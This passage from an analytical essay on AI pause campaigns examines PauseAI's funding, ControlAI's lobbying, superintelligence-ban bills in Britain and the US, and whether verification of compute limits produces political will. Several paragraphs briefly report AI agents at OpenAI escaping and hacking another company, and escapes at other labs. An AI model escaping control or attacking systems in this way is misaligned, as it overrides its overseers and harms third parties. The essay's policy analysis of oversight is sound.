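A movement that grows this fast may also change its purpose. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. PauseAI requires its chapters to accept shared positions and a code of conduct, and it can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. These rules control what chapters say in public better than they control what members want. If a government offered strong protection for workers but no halt, many supporters might be satisfied.

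PauseAI accepts some of this risk deliberately. Its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with fears about employment and leads people toward the larger danger. ControlAI would count the same message as a failure. In the message tests that CFG summarized, messages about jobs did far better than messages about existential risk, so PauseAI's approach will probably attract more people than ControlAI's, including more who would settle for less than a halt.

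### PauseAI's money

From 2023 to mid-2026, PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in total, or under $200,000 a year, while working in more than 15 countries. MIRI spent more than twelve times that total in 2025 alone. Volunteers do most of PauseAI's work. Its UK chapter cost about £100,000 a year, and its French chapter had its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members.

Da Rui and Fournes describe what PauseAI would do at three levels of annual funding:

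| Annual funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences for volunteers |
| About $1 million | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organizers, money for chapters, and expansion in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, senior public affairs staff in places like the UK and EU, a content team, PauseAI's first paid campaigns, and roughly ten times as much support for chapters |

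None of these includes verification research. The policy director would make PauseAI's demands more rigorous and organize lobbying by volunteers. An apparently older roadmap, written when PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank, has similar priorities. PauseAI planned to hire an organizer first, then social media and video staff if it had €200,000, and a policy director only if it had €600,000.

PauseAI thinks a pause requires political will in several major powers, and China would have to take part in any lasting halt, but PauseAI has no organized presence in Asia. Da Rui and Fournes hope that visible groups there would weaken the belief that the other side will never stop. They would focus on Asia if funding reached $1 million, so a shortage of money limits PauseAI's work on one of its own conditions for a pause.

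Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. This estimate is about building a movement, so it isn't directly comparable to ControlAI's 10 percent chance of a ban. It is also a personal judgment, supported mainly by how much PauseAI has done with little money. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, more than the federation can absorb, which supports the claim that it is shorter of staff and training than of interested people.

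PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. In late November, Gates (2026), who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded and could put new money to use within weeks. Gates was describing the field in general rather than PauseAI's accounts. PauseAI's finances threaten the part of its strategy that depends most on having trained people ready for a crisis, because a group that lives from one grant to the next will find it hard to keep them waiting.

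### The Future of Life Institute as a funder

Part of PauseAI's money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. Two years after its founding, PauseAI announced that the institute's support would help it grow and advertised four paid positions.

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute also published a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, which has separate leaders. According to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), the money is for raising public awareness and building community support for the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. PauseAI US says its main priority is getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

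Both grants support persuasion, but two grants are too few to show how the institute divides its money overall. A single donor can matter a lot to groups this small, since the $200,000 for PauseAI US is about what PauseAI Global spent in an average year.

### How the groups compare

Of the three campaigning organizations, only MIRI employs people to work out how states could verify a halt.

| Group | Main activity | Verification work | What it says is holding back a halt |
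|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Public communication, and research on how to design a halt | A technical governance team of about four people | Key decision makers are not on board, and governments have not built the means to halt |
| ControlAI | Briefing lawmakers and advertising to the public | No technical research; drafts treaty proposals and explains enforcement to officials | Most politicians and voters have never heard the extinction argument in plain terms |
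| PauseAI Global | Organizing volunteers, protests and messages to politicians | None; relies on policy groups such as MIRI | Countries and companies are racing, and politicians feel no pressure from voters to stop them |

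## How much political will has the persuasion produced?

By December 2026, campaigners had briefed hundreds of lawmakers, and legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed laws to ban superintelligence, but no government had committed to a halt. Briefings, views and signatures show how many people a campaign has reached, whereas bills, votes and negotiations are commitments, because they require politicians to use time and goodwill or give up some freedom to act later. The distinction is not always clear, since a sponsor may give up very little by proposing a bill that cannot pass.

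### The book and the briefings

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. By December, according to MIRI, interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views. Some journalists dismissed the book, but its endorsers included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, actor Whoopi Goldberg and right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, though people tend to be kind to authors they meet. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact or how much action would follow.

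ControlAI publishes more numbers. The table combines the results it reported in March (ControlAI, 2026) with later figures from its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, and from its page on its American work.

| By | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters | Messages from constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 200 | More than 110 in the UK | More than 160,000 |
| March 2026 | 279, plus more than 90 US congressional offices | | |
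| June 2026 | | | More than 195,000 |
| August 2026 | More than 400 | More than 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada | |

About 30,000 people sent the first 160,000 messages, roughly five each. The 90 congressional offices are about a sixth of all offices in Congress. ControlAI's count of American briefings includes staff as well as elected members. The 125 British supporters make up less than a tenth of the members of the two houses of Parliament, but that is still a lot for a campaign that began with no contacts and had about three people briefing politicians. About half of the British lawmakers they briefed later supported the campaign.

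The British total seems to have stalled, however. lgonza counted 125 signatures after sixteen months, around April 2026. ControlAI was still reporting "over 125" in August, even after the July news of OpenAI's escaped agents. The rounded figure may hide some growth, and ControlAI may have moved on to other work, such as drafting a bill. But the most receptive politicians may have signed first, in which case the next hundred signatures will be harder to get.

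The protests were small by the standards of national politics. In 2026, PauseAI US held a conference in Washington, arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people and rallied outside the Capitol. One participant thought the rally was good for solidarity but saw little sign that outsiders noticed it. Sixty volunteers can visit many offices in two days, but that is not the voter pressure PauseAI thinks politicians need.

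### What the supporters agreed to

In a signed statement, the British supporters recognized the risk of extinction from AI, called superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who opposes a halt could still sign this statement.

Comments by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with ControlAI, show how much room the wording leaves for different aims. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Berger said that companies were racing toward something they admit could threaten humanity's existence. Asked in effect what success would look like, she named both formal recognition of the threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible if the investment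 goes into narrow or modest systems, but they would conflict under an agreement as strict as MIRI's, which would ban large training runs everywhere.

Hearings in Canada went further, because committees have to choose how to spend limited time. Bourgon testified to a House of Commons committee in November 2025. Alfour and Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work, followed in December, and Miotti testified in March 2026. Leahy also addressed a Senate committee in April. ControlAI says its work led to the series, which also included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Many of these witnesses already wanted to stop superintelligence, so the hearings are better evidence of access to Parliament than of agreement among its members. In Britain, ControlAI's supporters have prompted two debates in the House of Lords.

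### The British bill

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime, restrict the technologies that lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines the banned systems as those able to get around or displace human authorities and so seriously damage national security.

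Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator introduced it rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack government support. Sobel seems to accept this, writing in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not deliver an international agreement but would make the government confront the threat. So far the bill shows commitment from one legislator and a few allies, who are still asking the government to act.

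### The first American bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the legislation on September 23. It would do several things at once:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
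- pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
- require that department's approval before a company deploys an advanced system
- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as one of the tools

Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Miotti's post *The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here* almost certainly refers to the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and the other bills before Congress at the time regulated AI without banning superintelligence. Miotti's earlier post about the "first bill" to ban it, whose title names no country, is probably about Sobel's bill.

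The ban could cover more than its name suggests. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Alignment pessimists usually use the term for something far more capable. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about the human level. If the bill were law, a court could reasonably question whether such a model was illegal. This breadth would suit people who want to stop early, but it would make the bill harder to pass.

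The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that has called for a verifiable US-China deal, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

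The November elections somewhat improved the prospects for legislation. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) had reported that many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors worried the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. But any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could also veto it.

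### Milder proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward many other proposals on advanced AI, and most of them would let development continue under supervision.

| Proposal | Sponsors | When | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | March 2026 | Stop the building of data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law |
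| Great American AI Act (draft) | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | June 2026 | Require transparency and give the federal AI testing center $100 million a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | July 2026 | Let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | September 2026 | Publish voluntary standards for deploying AI agents |
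| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | By December 2026 | Create a regulator, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | By December 2026 | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | One Republican backer so far | By December 2026 | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

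The Kill Switch Act comes closest to MIRI's off switch. It would require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their own models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among its supporters. The act deals with existing models, but MIRI also wants the power to stop companies from training new ones, and to do so jointly with other countries.

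The Stop Rogue AI Act appeared on the same day as the Sanders announcement. Common Dreams contrasted the act's voluntary guidelines with the much stronger powers that Sanders and Casar wanted. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had praised the Great American AI Act as the most serious safety bill so far, but reported that AI safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough.

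The last three proposals in the table were the major ones to regulate frontier AI in early December, according to a later Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward a halt because the government could use it to slow the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and MIRI's researchers have not ruled out superhuman AI within a year or two.

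### What governments have said

Donald Trump has heard of superintelligence and wants to build it first. At the UN General Assembly in September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also proposed replacing the word "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Xi Jinping, China's president, was visiting Washington that week, and Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna urged the two leaders to discuss limits. Trump's remarks support the critics who fear that politicians will treat warnings about superintelligence as a reason to race, though he may not have heard the argument that nobody could control it.

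Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has gone much further toward the campaigners. On November 30 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, which stops short of a ban. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. That order makes sense if a single country cannot solve the problem, but it also lets the government delay binding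 rules at home.

On November 23, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on the world to agree within a year on a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Although he can convene governments, he has no power to make them agree.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement cannot produce a halt without both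 leading AI powers, and this one would not produce a halt even if they joined.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI systems doing AI research would produce results faster than people could check them. They wanted governments to be able to slow this process, but did not ask them to slow it yet.

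The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, divided the letter into three claims and assessed each. It found real support for the first, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The length of software task that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple forecast by the research organization METR, AI does over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. But it was unclear whether automation had made AI improve faster overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested that it had, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August.

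IFP considered the second claim, that automation would be dangerous, plausible but hard to measure. If models improved every week instead of every few months, companies would have less time to prepare defenses against new hacking or biological abilities, and human oversight might weaken just as the models became harder to control.

IFP was most critical of the third claim, that the ability to "pace" AI research is a good response, because "pace" could mean almost any policy. It proposed a narrower version in which the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff into safety work or new uses for existing AI. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. It also wants the United States to build more data centers and extend its lead over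 China. Its 23 recommendations include a good deal of work on verification, so support for verification doesn't necessarily mean support for a halt.

The letter was not especially threatening to the signers' employers. IFP notes that Altman, Amodei and other company leaders have said they would support managing the pace of AI development. A few employees have gone further. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, supporting the Sanders–Casar ban.

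### Would voters accept the cost?

AP-NORC's October 2026 survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found concern, which respondents can express without giving anything up. A government that joined a halt would have to ask voters to accept slower medical and economic progress, stock market losses, and the risk that China was cheating. To find out whether they would, a pollster would have to describe these consequences in the question and then ask whether people would still vote for a candidate who imposed them.

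Voters' known priorities suggest caution about how much political will exists. As Wiblin observed, few people yet treat AI as a top issue, and extinction did worst of all the themes in CFG's message tests. Opposition to data centers is stronger and has brought Sanders and Bannon onto the same side, but people can object to a data center over its power use or noise without having a view on superintelligence. ControlAI refuses to support data center moratoriums because they do not address extinction risk.

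A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make predictions as extreme as extinction usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly so that its members would work to understand the subject. Congress can evidently act on AI without accepting the pessimists' argument, but it is then unlikely to order a halt.

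### How much credit do the campaigns deserve?

In the summer and fall of 2026, several alarming events pushed lawmakers in the same direction as the campaigns. Lieu and Moran unveiled the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, planned to investigate the same incident. Sanders and Casar cited escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when they announced their proposed ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they also complained that the companies had promised to stop if their technology became unsafe but had done little to keep their word.

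On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Current employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. MIRI and ControlAI had been telling politicians much the same thing for years, but Coxon's warning came from inside the industry, and he had given up his equity. The members may have responded quickly because someone had already briefed them, or they may have been hearing the argument for the first time. Comparing their names with ControlAI's list of American briefings would help settle this. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had four working days left before the election.

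The first 110 British signatures, the House of Lords debates and the Canadian hearings came before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, so the attack cannot have caused them. General progress in AI made the subject more newsworthy throughout this period, but it does not explain why lawmakers signed ControlAI's particular statement so soon after meeting its staff. ControlAI probably deserves most of the credit for the signatures.

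It also deserves much of the credit for the British bill, because it wrote the text and the bill's sponsor belongs to its coalition. The OpenAI hack mattered here too, since Sobel opened the case for the bill with it. Sobel also urged the government to put AI safety on the agenda of its G20 presidency, and Burnham announced in November that it would. The campaign may have contributed to that decision, though the G20 was an obvious place for any British government to raise the subject.

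Campaigners' influence on Sanders is harder to judge. In March, well before the attack, he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, reports that the bill's opening cites a 2023 public call for a six-month pause and a 2025 public statement about superintelligence, both organized by the Future of Life Institute. Campaigners had therefore given Sanders some of his arguments, but ControlAI would not support the bill. The later ban is closer to ControlAI's program and forbids "precursor" abilities, a term ControlAI also uses. But the two lists of abilities differ, since Casar's examples include deceiving people and helping to design weapons, while ControlAI's include hacking and automated AI research. ControlAI had said it was working with legislators abroad on similar bans, so it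 may have helped with this one, but the shared term is weak evidence that it did.

Industry lobbying makes the campaigns' influence harder to measure because it mostly opposes their goals. According to Miotti, lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI work in 2025, 370 percent more than before ChatGPT's release, which implies an earlier total of under $30 million. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fund the political group that opposes candidates who favor regulation. Yet Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight, which Trump has resisted. The industry is divided, sometimes within a single company, so its spending cannot fully explain why Congress has passed nothing. If the lobbyists are effective, though, the campaigns may have persuaded more lawmakers than the record of bills and votes suggests.

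## Does verification create political will, or does will make up for weak verification?

No government has yet let a rival's inspectors into its AI data centers, and people who study a halt disagree about what would make one do so. MIRI's researchers think that governments that badly wanted a halt could verify it with crude but intrusive inspections. A common view in arms control is that governments will not restrain themselves until they can check on each other, which would make verification a source of political will. If political will comes suddenly, for example after a disaster, governments may need verification tools that take years to build.

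### Access in place of technology

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart admitted that many of the best verification tools did not exist yet, but they argued that more access, such as inspections of data centers, could often substitute for them. In the abstract on MIRI's website, they make this conditional on "sufficient political will from the relevant actors". They assumed strong political will, with the major powers as committed to cooperating on AI as the United States was to its response to the September 11 attacks, and treating AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials.

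Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to every data center that holds AI chips, possibly including military ones. It would also have to prove that it had no secret research program, which could mean opening classified projects to inspectors and letting them interview its scientists. Even an honest government would face these demands, because its rival could not tell whether it was cheating.

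If inspectors could not trust their monitoring equipment, the operator would have to show them everything the chips were doing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes a last resort in which governments switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This needs almost no new technology, but the chips would earn no income while off. Governments can therefore make up for missing monitoring devices, but they would have to reveal secrets or lose income.

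Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on advanced AI. It also notes that Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty and accused the United States of not complying. Governments that accept inspectors may therefore later refuse them, which matters because a halt might have to last for decades.

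START was also easier to verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missiles in silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and built for one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its building may be full of trade secrets. AI data centers fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

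An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. According to Daley, the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading AI company organizes its research.

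American officials fear that cooperation would help China catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that developers could use a test of an AI system's hacking ability to train that ability into a system. Research on how AI models work internally, which scientists pursue partly for safety, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Chinese officials have reason to fear that inspectors would be spies. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Inspections would be much more useful for intelligence than talks.

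The argument that political will can make up for weak verification is convincing as a claim about engineering, because inspectors who can go anywhere and switch off anything do not need chips with built-in monitoring. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because anyone can explain a refusal as a lack of will, so no refusal could count against the argument. It also assumes a degree of commitment that no major power has shown.

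### Why governments want to check on each other

Scher and Thiergart did not think political will was enough on its own. They warned that a government might break an agreement because it would keep the benefits of more advanced AI for itself while everyone shared the risk of catastrophe. If each government reasons this way, they may all race even though they would all have preferred to stop.

A simple example shows how verification could help. Suppose a government rates the possible outcomes on a scale where higher is better:

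| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

This government likes a mutual halt best and dreads being the only one to stop. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability q, it values halting at 10q and racing at 8q + 4(1 − q), so halting is better only if q is above two-thirds. A government that was 60 percent sure of its rival's compliance would therefore race. If inspectors raised its confidence to 70 percent, it would halt, even though its preferences were the same.

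Persuasion can change the same decision. If the government becomes convinced that nobody can control superintelligence, it may lower the value it puts on racing alone from 8 to 4, the same as racing together. It would then need to be only 40 percent sure that its rival would halt, so political will can partly make up for weak verification.

Suppose instead that the government rates winning the race at 12, higher than a mutual halt. Trust in the rival no longer helps, because the government itself would want to cheat. Inspectors could still deter it. If being caught would restart the race, which the government rates at 4, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught early enough exceeds one in four. But verification, as Daley puts it, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", so a government that prefers an open race to a mutual halt has no reason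 to sign, however good the inspectors are.

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues argue that the political feasibility of an agreement "can hinge on" whether states can tell if others are complying, and that investment in verification today can shape what is politically possible later. Scher and Thiergart similarly write that good verification could be a catalyst for agreements, as it has been in the past. Neither report claims that verification tools alone would make a government want a halt.

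*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model of a pause between two rival countries. Each can choose whether to join, monitoring is costly, and either may advance in secret. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one numerical example, this condition holds for 18.9 months, but it lasts until month 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring halves. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they show why cheaper verification could matter even to governments that already want a pause. A country that expected to gain nothing from cooperating would not pay for monitoring, even if it were cheap.

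### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation for why arms control is so rare, and Daley applies it to AI. Governments need enough transparency to judge whether an enemy is complying, but the same transparency can reveal weaknesses the enemy could exploit in a later war. Better monitoring does not always help, because a system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run may also reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments through its activity logs, or the reliability of a country's computers through their outages. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from data that inspectors stored years earlier.

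Daley expects fear of espionage to produce a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that no instrument can settle how much checking is enough. Experts can say how likely a violation is to go unnoticed, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

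If Daley is right, better detection will not create much political will unless it also protects secrets. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could do so against a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues designed a recording device that leaves the data with the operator, which is a step toward such a system. Intelligence agencies would still combine whatever inspectors learned with satellite images, hiring records and other information.

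### Acting before the window closes

Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks lasting AI governance may come only after a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating. PauseAI is training volunteers for such a moment. But many verification tools take years to build, and governments might decide to act within weeks.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments that came to see AI development as an unacceptable risk would still be able to restrain it. The paper lists 15 ways they could lose this ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

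| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Untracked existing chips; untracked production of new chips | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing them; releasing them; releasing ones that can survive without human help | | |
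| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of verification; weak enforcement |

Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, and four reversible, three of them political. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but researchers will still know the algorithms they have discovered. This is the best argument for working on verification before the will for a halt exists, because there may be much less left to control if that will comes late.

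A halt would be harder to verify once a dangerous model had been trained. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and training leaves copies on many chips, so a developer who honestly deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. Inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centers. This is a problem for anyone waiting for a crisis, because the accident that alarms governments may involve such a model.

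Barnett also argues that governments that don't trust chip monitoring may refuse verification altogether, which would worsen the problems of untracked chips and unreliable monitoring. In that case, political will and verification would strengthen or weaken together, and it would make little sense to ask which comes first.

Barnett recommends five steps that governments could take now:

- Find existing AI chips, fight smuggling, require tamper-resistant location tracking on new chips, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
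- Keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- Pay for research on chip monitoring until it can withstand attacks by a state.
- Require AI developers to report their systems' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks, and protect employees who report wrongdoing.
- Begin diplomacy between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of major AI data centers and updates on what each side's AI can do.

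None of these would stop anyone from developing AI, and Barnett considers their costs relatively small. They need some political will, but it could come from people who oppose a halt. The company employees who wrote to the US government in July, for instance, asked for the tools to slow AI research but didn't ask the government to use them yet. The off switch that MIRI proposed in 2024 also relies on the difference between being able to stop and deciding to stop.

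The argument is weaker on timing. Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would apply at almost any date, so a government that doubts the danger will want to know what harm the early steps might do. Requiring location tracking on chips could hurt sales, and disclosing unreleased capabilities could reveal what a company considers its most valuable secret.

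Two of the steps, export controls and diplomacy, may also conflict. Export controls would keep chipmaking concentrated, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, which makes diplomacy harder. The controls may also encourage China to build a separate supply chain. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought the companies were probably many years behind.

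Verification would still have to improve after governments signed an agreement. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. The other side therefore has less time to respond once it discovers the project.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

All three explanations can be tested against a case from nuclear diplomacy. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a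 full ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal.

Someone who believes that will can substitute for technology could argue that more determined leaders might have settled on five inspections a year. Both governments had accepted in principle that inspectors would make up for the limits of seismology, and their positions were only four visits a year apart. Daley adds that no seismologist had derived either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and the Soviet side also had to weigh the risk of espionage. This explanation fits the facts, but it would fit them equally well if the negotiation had succeeded.

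The treaty bears out the more specific prediction that governments will commit only to what they can check. The two governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance and exempted the kind that required inspectors on the ground. They were willing to give up some testing, and their ability to verify a ban seems to have determined which kinds.

But better seismology did not quickly bring a full ban. Opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of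 the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Verification had made a full ban much more practical, but too few senators wanted one, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

Timing explains more of the outcome than either political will or verification alone. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders and gave them a reason to act, but the monitoring system that might have narrowed their differences did not exist. They signed what they could verify then, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests took another 33 years. If scientists from both sides had already tested a system together, Washington might have accepted fewer inspections, or it might have found new objections. A single case cannot settle the question.

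After 1963, both countries continued to develop nuclear weapons by testing them underground. Governments that negotiated about AI in a hurry might likewise limit large training runs, which are fairly visible, and leave out research on algorithms and work on small clusters. Such an agreement could delay superintelligence, but it wouldn't prevent it if developers could get there through the activities left out.

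### What would China and the United States accept?

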